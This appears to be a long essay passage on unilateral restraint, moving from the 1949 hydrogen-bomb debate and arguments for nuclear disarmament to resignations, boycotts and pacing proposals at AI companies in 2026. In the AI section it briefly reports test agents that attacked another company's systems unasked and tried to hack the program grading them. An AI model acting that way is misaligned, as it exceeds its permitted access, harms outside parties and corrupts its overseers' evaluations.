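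The 1991 promises also included no inspections. American officials later complained that Russia had not fulfilled all of them, and outside experts still estimate that Russia has more than a thousand tactical warheads. The United States could tolerate the uncertainty because it had kept thousands of long-range nuclear weapons.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

In 1949 American scientists proposed restraint towards a much less promising partner, Joseph Stalin's government, which had tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August. After the test, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to make hydrogen nuclei fuse. A memorandum in the US State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* warned that one such bomb could obliterate 100 square miles or more.

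Oppenheimer chaired the advisers, and all eight who attended opposed developing the hydrogen bomb, even though their report, General Advisory Committee (1949), gave the project a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years. Six of them wanted the United States to renounce the bomb unconditionally. They thought it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that building it would not deter the Soviet Union from doing the same. If Stalin used hydrogen bombs, they argued, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic ones. The report also recommended more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

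The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the hydrogen bomb an evil thing in any light. They wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They wrote that the United States could very probably detect another power's test even without inspectors.

Fermi and Rabi's proposal depended much more on the Soviet reply than the majority's did. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports that Fermi reluctantly accepted that America would have to build the bomb if the Soviets did, while Oppenheimer and the chemist James Conant opposed it even then. None of the three had been consistent. Fermi had urged work on the bomb since 1947, and Oppenheimer and Conant had supported it until that September.

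Supporters of the hydrogen bomb thought the Soviet Union was certain to get one. They argued that if the United States abstained, it would be choosing to become a second-class power at best and to surrender at worst. President Harry Truman sided with them on 31 January 1950.

The physicist Herbert York, who had directed an American weapons laboratory, later tried to work out what Truman had avoided. York (1975), in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint. He also assumed that the United States would have kept improving its atomic bombs, and would have started a crash programme after the Soviet test of August 1953, which drew part of its power from fusion. He then estimated when each side would have tested a "superbomb", a hydrogen bomb whose power designers could increase almost without limit:

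| | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | November 1955 |

Even in the worst case, the two countries would have tested superbombs within a few months of each other. York argued that the gap would have mattered little, because it usually takes several years to turn a successful test into a large stock of weapons, and America had more factories. America had also tested an ordinary atomic bomb equivalent to 500,000 tons of TNT in November 1952, which was enough to destroy almost any target. At best, neither side would have tested a superbomb before Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, and the two leaders might have agreed to do without it. York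 thought the chance of that was much less than even.

His most probable alternative is less well supported than his worst one. He expected that without the American test of 1952 the Soviets would have taken longer, because the test proved that a much better design existed and its fallout might have contained clues. Soviet weapons scientists later said they learned nothing useful from the fallout. But they did know about the explosion, and knowing that something is possible often helps people who are trying to invent it.

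*Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) supports York's dates. The Soviet Union took three years to match the design that the United States tested in November 1952. The often-cited gap of about ten months is measured to the Soviet test of August 1953, but that device was a boosted atomic bomb. The United States could therefore have waited longer than Truman's supporters supposed.

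### Sakharov on how Stalin would have responded

Sakharov supplied the ideas behind both Soviet devices, and he had no doubt that Fermi and Rabi's pledge would have failed. In his memoirs he wrote that Stalin's government would have seen any American move to abandon the hydrogen bomb as either a trick or stupidity. Either way, it would have avoided the trap and exploited the mistake as soon as it could.

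Sakharov was not one of Stalin's advisers, and in 1950 he was a 28-year-old physicist who still believed much of the official ideology, but he knew how the people building the bomb thought. The American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* quotes him as saying that his position in the 1940s and 1950s was "practically a mirror image" of Edward Teller's. Teller was the leading American advocate of the hydrogen bomb. Each man thought his own country needed the weapon to protect itself from the other's.

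Other evidence supports this. In Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), the historian David Holloway argues that Stalin would have wanted an atomic bomb however openly the Americans had treated him, because their monopoly worried him. Stalin also expected Washington to threaten him with the bomb, and took a hard line over Berlin to show that threats would not work. A leader who thinks like that is unlikely to answer a concession with one of his own. According to Amok Dispatch, a book catalogue, Holloway also doubts that American restraint over the hydrogen bomb would have changed Stalin's policy.

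Soviet leaders responded to an exaggerated idea of American work. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* describes how the spy Klaus Fuchs passed on information so elaborate that they took it as proof of an intensive American effort. In 1948 they set up an extra team, which included Sakharov, although the American project had low priority at the time. If a president had renounced the bomb a year later, he would have had to persuade Stalin that the large programme Stalin thought he had discovered did not exist.

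Sakharov's judgement damages Fermi and Rabi's case much more than that of the six who wanted to renounce the bomb unconditionally, since the six had allowed for a Soviet bomb from the start. He was also judging Stalin's government, and Stalin died in March 1953. After watching a hydrogen bomb test in 1955, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet programme, told a friend that nobody must ever use such a weapon. Khrushchev came to describe the choice as peaceful coexistence or the most destructive war in history. Restraint might therefore have had some chance by 1955, though it was hopeless in 1950.

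### Lackey's case for disarming alone

In "Missiles and Morals" (1982), the American philosopher Douglas Lackey argued that the United States should give up its nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union kept all of its own. His argument was utilitarian, comparing the expected harm from each policy. Sterba, another philosopher, notes that Lackey compared disarmament with both "victory" and "détente" strategies, two ways of staying armed.

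Lackey later reduced the argument to a ratio. If both countries have nuclear weapons, a war will probably devastate both, and he reckoned that this would be about fifteen times as bad as a one-sided attack on a disarmed United States. Deterrence is then better only if it makes nuclear war less than one-fifteenth as likely as disarmament would, and Lackey did not believe that it did.

His ratio gives these break-even points:

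| Chance of a two-sided war under deterrence | Disarming causes less expected harm if the chance of a one-sided attack is below |
|---:|---:|
| 1% | 15% |
| 2% | 30% |
| 5% | 75% |
| 7% | Any chance, even certainty |

When the risk is above about 6.7%, or one in fifteen, Lackey's conclusion follows even if the Soviet Union is sure to attack. Such a race ruins even the winner, so restraint makes sense whether or not the rival reciprocates. Nobody knows what the real risk was. The superpowers never fought a nuclear war, but with a 1% chance of one each year, they would still have had a 64% chance of avoiding one for 45 years. The risk over the whole period would have been 36%, far above Lackey's threshold.

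The chance of an attack on a disarmed country is just as uncertain. The only nuclear attacks were on Japan, which had no nuclear weapons. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while only the Americans had the bomb, and Stalin felt safe enough to blockade West Berlin in 1948. That is weak evidence about the 1980s, because the Americans had only 13 bombs in 1947 and 56 in 1948, according to Carnegie Quarterly. A Soviet government with thousands of missiles could have made much more frightening demands.

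Lackey's ratio also leaves out most of what his critics feared. A disarmed United States might have had to submit to Soviet demands even without an attack. West Germany and Japan might have built their own nuclear weapons once they lost American protection. In a crisis, Washington might have tried to rearm in a hurry, which would have given Moscow a reason to strike first. Each of these risks adds to the expected harm of disarming, so disarming stops being the better policy at a lower chance of attack.

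Gregory Kavka, a philosopher who replied to Lackey in 1983, doubted that anyone could calculate the expected utilities, or averages, that Lackey's method needs. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), he allowed for cases in which the stakes are enormous but nobody can make that calculation reliably. In 1980 he had proposed another rule for choosing between a smaller risk of a greater disaster and a larger risk of a lesser one. If people know which risk is larger but not by how much, they should choose the policy most likely to avoid disaster altogether. Kavka thought Soviet domination after disarmament was more likely than nuclear war under deterrence, so his rule permitted deterrence.

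The rule is sensible when the two disasters are roughly equally bad, but much less so if one might kill most of humanity, since a country can recover from foreign domination, as Poland and Hungary did after 1989. Jeff McMahan (1986) took the opposite view from Kavka. He argued that a policy is better if it makes the very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a much less bad one more likely, as long as the increase is not significantly bigger than the decrease and there are no other serious drawbacks. He concluded that the United States should disarm and rely on non-nuclear defence.

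McMahan's condition is far stricter than Lackey's. Suppose disarmament removes a 2% chance of nuclear war and creates a 20% chance of a one-sided attack. Lackey would disarm, because 20% is below his limit of 30%. McMahan's principle would not support this, because disarming adds ten times as much risk as it removes. Kavka would keep the weapons. All three would probably disarm if doing so replaced a 10% risk of war with a 5% risk of attack or domination, so much of their disagreement was about what the Soviet Union would do.

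In his 1983 reply to Lackey, "Unilateral versus Mutual Disarmament", the political theorist Russell Hardin raised an option missing from Lackey's ratio. Both countries might disarm together, or at least make deep cuts, which would be better than either policy in the table. If one country's remaining weapons give the other a reason to agree, scrapping them all at once removes that reason. The objection is weaker if no agreement is in sight, as in the early 1980s, when each year of waiting carried a risk of war. But within a decade Gorbachev was matching Bush's cuts, and Bush still had thousands of warheads to bargain with.

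## Leaving or boycotting AI companies

An employee or customer of an AI company can withhold only their own labour or money, which the company can usually replace. This gives them less leverage than Bush had with Gorbachev, since he could offer cuts in a huge arsenal.

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, employ researchers to work on alignment, or making AI models reliably pursue the aims their makers intend. Some of these researchers say nobody yet knows how to do this. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

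An accident earlier in the year had added to their fears. A group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack into the program that was grading them. The agents did little damage, but he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the whole internet.

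### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways of responding to an organisation that is getting worse. Exit means leaving it or no longer buying from it. Voice means trying to change it from within, by complaining, arguing or voting.

Losing customers doesn't always force a company to improve or close, although economists tended to assume it did. In Nigeria, Hirschman had seen the state railway stay bad even as its customers switched to lorries. The government covered the railway's losses, so exit put no pressure on the managers. Exit also weakened voice, because the customers who left were the ones most likely to have complained.

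Threatening to leave can also give employees more influence within a company. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The staff were not asking for more caution, but they had far more power over OpenAI than any one of them would have had by resigning, because nearly all of them made the same threat at once and had other jobs available.

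Hirschman noticed that people can't fully leave an organisation whose actions affect everyone. A researcher who resigns from an AI company will still live with whatever it builds, so they have a reason to keep objecting from outside. Hirschman was also suspicious of officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but kept their posts. Each could believe that the policy would be worse without him, so staying seemed more important as the policy got worse.

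### When votes achieve more than boycotts

"Exit versus Voice" (2022), by Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, compares two strategies in a mathematical model of companies that harm outsiders, for example by polluting. Exit means selling a company's shares (divestment) or refusing its products (boycott), and voice means shareholders voting to make the company clean. In the model, voting produces the best result for society if most shareholders care even slightly about other people, whereas divestment and boycotts do so only if everybody cares a good deal. If most shareholders are entirely selfish, exit works better than voting, though neither generally produces the best result.

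A shareholder needs only a little concern for other people to vote for preventing harm. Suppose a company can prevent $150 million of harm by spending $100 million. If the proposal passed, a shareholder who owns a millionth of the company would lose $100, and everyone else would gain about $50 million overall. If her vote decided the matter, she would vote yes even if she valued a dollar for other people at only a thousandth of a cent for herself, because their gain would be worth $500 to her.

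If a concerned shareholder sells her shares, someone less concerned buys them at a slightly lower price. The company becomes clean only if so many people sell that its value falls by more than the $100 million it would cost to change. A boycott has the same weakness, because it lowers the price of the product and other customers buy more. If supply and demand respond equally to price, every 100 purchases that boycotters give up reduce total sales by only 50.

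The result depends on several assumptions. Shareholders own small pieces of many companies, so none of them loses much when one company changes. Somebody can put the question to a vote, each shareholder votes as if their vote might decide it, and the managers carry out the decision. The company can stop the harm at a known cost. Without a vote, managers maximise the company's market value.

Several of these assumptions fail for frontier AI. Larry Page and Sergey Brin control most of the votes at Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg controls most of them at Meta. A trust with no financial stake can appoint a majority of Anthropic's directors, and a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's. Ordinary shareholders would probably lose a vote to stop building more powerful models, if they could hold one at all. If they won, they would remove only their own company's contribution to the danger,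 whereas a factory that stops polluting ends all the harm it causes. The model gives good reason to doubt that selling shares will slow AI down, but it doesn't show that shareholders have a better way to do so.

Employees differ from both groups in the model. They have no vote as employees, but a company can't hire a skilled researcher as easily as an investor can buy a share. They also know things that outsiders don't.

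### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, aged 27, had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence would be AI more capable than humans, and a self-improving system would help to build its own successors.

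Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but they thought no one else would act responsibly and so felt they had to build the technology first. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that he considered Anthropic's efforts genuine, but he did not believe any company could build such technology responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

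Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he left Anthropic with no shares in the company, because he had been there for only four months and employees must stay for six before they own any. He still had shares in OpenAI. Having no Anthropic shares made it harder to dismiss his warning as advertising for Anthropic's products. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners later.

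Coxon's most alarming claim was that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Senior people in the industry had already said much the same in public, so he was not exposing hidden misconduct. His claim had more effect because he acted on it and colleagues who had not resigned then confirmed it.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Marks wrote that senior employees tend to be the most worried. He said the companies carry on because they face commercial pressure and fear being overtaken by less careful rivals. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as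 Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI. It also quotes Amodei as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

On 12 September, four days after the resignation, Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress. Within nine hours, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds frontier models, all endorsed it (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

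### What the resignation caused

Coxon's resignation clearly prompted the statements by Hubinger and Marks, who were answering him. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, credits the resignation with bringing the AI safety debate to public attention that week, but says that Amodei's essay "isn't necessarily a direct response" to it.

The essay gives two other reasons for its change of policy. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build the next generation, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly aligned agents might do. Both reasons, and much of the movement for a slowdown, existed before Coxon resigned. At the end of July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had asked for ways to slow the automation of AI research, and Amodei had joined their appeal. OpenAI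 had halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing for a pause and a ban on the most advanced AI.

The heads of the companies also had commercial and political reasons to speak. Congressional elections were less than two months away, data centres were unpopular, and legislators were demanding action. The companies might have much preferred a voluntary slowdown to the one Sanders wanted.

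The resignation therefore most likely affected when and how strongly Amodei spoke, rather than what he believed. Altman, Musk and Hassabis were responding to Amodei's essay, so Coxon's influence on them was at most indirect. On 12 September Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Nobody outside the companies can say whether they would have done this in September without Coxon.

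On slowing the technology, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to acting on the agreement. Amodei disclosed on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed training (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). That was twelve weeks after Coxon left, and much else had happened in between.

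Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier departure from OpenAI had an effect that is easier to trace. When he left in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them and said it would not take back their shares. Kokotajlo was objecting to one rule that OpenAI could easily change by itself, whereas Coxon was asking for something that he thought no company could do alone.

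### Bengio's appeal to researchers

A month after Coxon resigned, Yoshua Bengio asked others to do the same. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI models. In an open letter to researchers published on 8 October, *Bengio* (2026), he wrote that he had ignored warnings for years because he loved his work and needed to believe it was safe. He suspected some of his readers were ignoring warnings for the same reasons.

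Bengio accepts that employees have real reasons to stay, above all that they have far more information and resources than the public. But he argues that the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal for that work, which is to make the next model easier to ship. If he is right, an alignment researcher can speed up the release of a dangerous system by making it behave well enough to sell.

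He also rejects the argument that America must beat China, or that one company must beat the others, because he thinks none of them is ready to build such systems safely. He sees the kind of race described in the previous section, which ruins even the winner. Someone who believes that has little reason to care whether their own company is ahead.

Bengio could offer researchers an alternative to AI companies. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and he wrote that the governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. Having somewhere else to work makes leaving more useful than refusing was for Williams's chemist George, who had no other job to go to. But Bengio was recruiting for an organization he founded, which may bias his confidence in its approach. A researcher who doubts that LawZero will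 succeed might still leave to work for a government or an independent evaluator.

People who leave one AI company have often joined or founded another. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they wanted more attention to safety. Leike joined Anthropic after resigning from OpenAI. Such moves may improve the second company, but they don't reduce the number of people building frontier models, and Anthropic's founding added a competitor.

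### The dispute over SURA

In the autumn of 2026 Scott Alexander named this kind of appeal SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", in order to argue against it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes the definition in full. Under SURA, companies and countries that understand the danger should stop building advanced AI whether or not they expect their rivals to continue. Employees who understand it should quit, even if they work on alignment or think their company is morally better than its competitors.

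In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that anyone who believes their frontier company is recklessly building something that could end the world should quit at once and then explain their concerns to the world's media and governments. Coxon did the first of these and much of the second.

Alexander's first choice is for everyone, including governments, to agree on a pause. He repeats this in a later reply to Buterin, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. He objects to SURA because he thinks governments probably won't agree, and that humanity's chances would then depend on the companies that take alignment seriously. He argues that those companies will be less careful when it matters most if the employees who care most about alignment have all resigned. As Mowshowitz summarises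 him, Alexander thinks SURA is bad even for the chances of a pause, and that it makes sense only on certain assumptions, including that quitting helps to raise awareness.

Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, answers that quitting a major lab while raising the alarm "obviously works". He agrees with Alexander that many of the good outcomes may not include a pause, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks some people can work for a pause while others prepare for its failure. He expects moderate versions of SURA to help even without a pause, though he isn't certain.

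Coxon's resignation supports Mowshowitz's view on awareness, since it reached more people in a week than most campaigns do in years. It supports his view on results less well, for the reasons already given. It may also be hard to repeat, because the tenth researcher to resign with the same warning will probably get less attention than the first, unless so many leave together that the company has trouble operating.

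Coxon's case also depended on people who had not followed SURA. Nolan points out that other researchers had resigned with similar warnings, but this time senior staff still at the company publicly agreed. If Hubinger and Marks had quit a year earlier, they could not have confirmed Coxon's claims from the inside. But they had worked at Anthropic for some time, and it took Coxon's resignation to start this exchange.

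### Who replaces them, and what those who stay can do

Much of the disagreement is about facts that nobody has measured well, such as who replaces the people who leave. A company might have 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 care more about safety than about winning. If 60 of those 100 resign and the company replaces them with people who don't share their concerns, it is back to full strength, but the cautious group has fallen from 10% of its researchers to 4%. This is what Alexander fears. Losing those cautious researchers may be worth it if the company can't find good replacements, or if the resignations lead to a law that binds every company.

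The harder a researcher is to replace, the more good they do by leaving a job that makes models more capable, and the more harm they do by leaving alignment work that really does reduce the danger. SURA tells both kinds of researcher to quit. That is consistent if Bengio is right that safety work mainly helps the company ship its next model, but otherwise the two cases need separate answers.

People also disagree about how much influence the cautious employees have. Anthropic has probably had a higher proportion of them than any other frontier company, yet in February 2026 it removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models. It argued that pausing alone would leave the industry to less careful rivals. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left about three months before writing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh,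 2026), was disturbed that any decision that might put the company behind needed such a strong case. He believes his former colleagues are sincere altruists and that this is part of the problem, because the more certain they are that Anthropic is better than its competitors, the more easily they can justify compromises that keep it ahead.

However, Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to growing alarm. Their own researchers had helped to raise that alarm by signing the July letter while still employees. The pauses were short, though, and by 28 August OpenAI had begun to train a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

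A researcher deciding whether to leave could ask when their objections last led the company to give up something it wanted. If they can name a case, Alexander's argument has some force for them. If they can't, they may be like Hirschman's officials, who kept their influence by never using it. They could also agree with colleagues on a point at which they would all resign, which would give them some of the power that OpenAI's staff had in 2023.

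### Boycotts by users

Users can leave much more easily than employees, but each departure matters less. The largest AI boycott so far followed OpenAI's agreement with the Department of Defense in February 2026. A campaign called QuitGPT was already urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on 28 February as the day before. Claude, whose maker Anthropic had just refused the Pentagon's terms, became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

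QuitGPT said in early March that more than 1.5 million people had taken part, including people who had only shared its messages. OpenAI had just reported more than 900 million weekly users, about 50 million of them paying, so the campaign had about one participant for every 600 users. Even if all 1.5 million had cancelled $20-a-month subscriptions, OpenAI would have lost $360 million a year, less than 3% of its 2025 revenue of about $13 billion.

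OpenAI nevertheless changed the agreement within days, adding more explicit wording against the surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Employees and civil liberties groups had criticised it too, so the change can't be credited to the boycott alone. But conditions favoured the boycott, because its complaint was specific, OpenAI cared about its reputation, and users could easily switch to a rival product.

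That ease of switching limits what such a boycott can achieve. Moving to Claude made sense for someone who wanted to punish OpenAI or reward Anthropic for its refusal, but it didn't help someone who wanted fewer people to fund frontier AI, because the money went to another frontier company.

In September 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, published "The Case for Boycotting Generative AI", which targets the technology rather than one company. Fewer people are likely to join such a boycott, because they would have to give up something useful that has no close substitute. A complete boycott is also hard because companies have built AI into search engines, phones and office software.

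The usual objection is that nobody can boycott AI out of existence, and that prediction is almost certainly correct. Businesses and governments buy a great deal of AI, and in 2025 Anthropic got most of its revenue from businesses. Investors have funded much of the industry's growth before any profits. Anyone can download some capable models and run them without paying a company. When computing power is scarce, customers who leave also free some of it for other customers or for training new models, as in Broccardo, Hart and Zingales's account of boycotts. Most ChatGPT users don't pay, so their departure may even save OpenAI money in the short run.

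But a boycott can achieve something smaller than abolition, such as OpenAI's changes to its military contract. Publishers, schools and charities can also decide not to use AI for particular jobs, and are more likely to if many of their readers, students or donors object. A minority like the undergraduate writers who rejected AI outright won't stop a company from training its next model, but a university might well keep a way for them to complete a course without AI.

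### Refusing to use AI at work

An employee whose manager requires them to use AI can't simply cancel a subscription. In the United States, federal civil rights law requires employers to accommodate a worker's sincere religious beliefs unless this would cause undue hardship. Since the Supreme Court decided *Groff v. DeJoy* in 2023, an employer that refuses an accommodation has to show that the burden would be substantial in the context of its whole business.

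Courts have applied this law to a worker who refused a technology. Beverly Butcher, an evangelical Christian, had worked at a West Virginia coal mine for more than 35 years when it introduced a hand scanner to record attendance. He believed that using it would associate him with the Mark of the Beast, a sign of the Antichrist in the Book of Revelation. His employer refused to exempt him, although it had let two workers with injured hands type in a number instead. He retired. A jury found that the company had broken the law, and in 2017 an appeals court upheld an award of about $587,000.

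An employee with a religious objection to AI could make a similar claim, but it would be harder for someone with Coxon's reasons. American rules protect moral beliefs held as strongly as religious convictions, but not political opinions or personal preferences. An employer could argue that a fear of extinction is a prediction about technology rather than a moral belief. British law protects some philosophical beliefs, and a tribunal decided in 2020 that ethical veganism was one of them. But the law doesn't protect opinions based on the current state of information, so it might not cover an objection that would disappear if researchers solved alignment.

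An exemption lets the worker avoid complicity but puts almost no pressure on anyone. An employer must grant one only when it can manage without that person's cooperation, and it could lawfully refuse if so many workers objected that the business suffered. Similarly, Britain's wartime government could accommodate conscientious objectors largely because it could manage without them.

Workers have won more by refusing together. Hollywood's film and television writers struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under the agreement that ended the strike, studios can't require writers to use AI, and writers can decline without giving a reason. The studios needed scripts, and AI could not yet write good ones.

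## Should an AI company or a country stop alone?

Hollywood's studios could not go on for long without their writers, but if one frontier AI company stops building more powerful models, its rivals can continue with their own researchers, computers and customers. Stopping alone reduces the danger only if the rivals also stop, if the company's own work was a large part of the danger, or if the company uses the time to make other companies' AI safer too.

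In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) uses "capability restraint" to mean the ability to steer AI development and hold it back when safety requires. Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself. He argues that safe development depends on this restraint, on progress in making AI safe, and on the ability to judge how risky the next step is. Most people in the 2026 dispute wanted more restraint but disagreed about whether one company or one country should start without the others.

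### Anthropic's case for staying in the race

Anthropic's position shifted during the year. In January its chief executive, Dario Amodei, already considered AI a threat to human existence. But *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) reports that he thought slowing it down was impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. In June the company said that developers should establish a way to slow down or pause if AI systems began to improve themselves faster than society could manage the risks. *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports its warning that a slowdown by one party could backfire, because everyone might end up less safe if less cautious developers kept advancing.

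By September Amodei wanted to go slower. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that he had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers could learn far more from the models of 2026, and he thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

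He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee to check whether it kept its safety commitments, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. The companies would need help from governments, because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

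Anthropic committed to the first step of the plan, letting evaluators in, without waiting for anyone else. Puel describes this as the first time an AI company had promised unilateral measures, but calls the measures modest. Letting evaluators in makes a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't cause one. The parts of the plan that would slow development depended on other companies and governments.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it ever lost that belief.

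Anthropic could plainly halt its own work, so "infeasible" can only describe a halt by everyone. The benefits of AI are a strong argument against giving it up for good and a weaker one against a year's delay, although some patients who might have lived would die in that year. The argument about authoritarian states bears most directly on stopping alone, but Amodei doesn't think it rules out all restraint. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports Amodei's view that America has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei and his critics therefore disagree mainly about how long America can safely slow down.

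Amodei also thinks Anthropic does more good inside the race than outside it. In his strategy, which he calls the "Race to the Top", Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and some people take jobs there because of it. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

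This theory of how rivals come to reciprocate is plausible for practices that hurt a company less than losing good recruits would. It is much less plausible for a halt, because a rival that stopped training new models might please some recruits but would fall behind on the product it sells.

Amodei concedes that setting an example works best for the company in the lead, but that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic encourages others to join two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate, so he thinks the second race doesn't justify the first. He adds that Anthropic could set an example from second place, and Amodei agrees, though he says the strategy would be less powerful there.

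Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for a slower race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubted that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A slowdown that bound every company might benefit the leading one, but stopping alone would not, so the evidence of Anthropic's sincerity is what it has given up on its own.

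### Zarkesh on staying ahead

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and left in the summer of 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the company's existence made the world better off. In a letter to his former colleagues, he described how its strategy changed. At first the company was unsure whether to do research on making AI more capable at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Eventually people there came to think that pushing the frontier forward was desirable.

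The fourth premise of the critics' argument, that good people stay good and do not speed up the danger, could fail even if everyone remains sincere, because sincere altruists can justify compromises that keep the better company in the lead.

There is some evidence that Anthropic has sped up. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that Anthropic had invited to review its internal data and interview its staff, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR's researchers believed that much of the speedup came from AI's help.

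METR's estimate doesn't show how much Anthropic sped up anyone else. OpenAI and Google would have competed with each other even if Anthropic had never existed, and nobody can know how the past five years would have gone without it. But Amodei accepts that a leading company accelerates the field, so he and Zarkesh disagree about how large the effect is and whether the benefits outweigh it. Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

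### What companies have actually paused

No frontier company has stopped trying to build more powerful models. OpenAI halted training for two weeks in August 2026. Anthropic's delay is longer but narrower. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the announcement that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to align the model better and to protect its weights, the numbers learned in training, which a thief could copy and run. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

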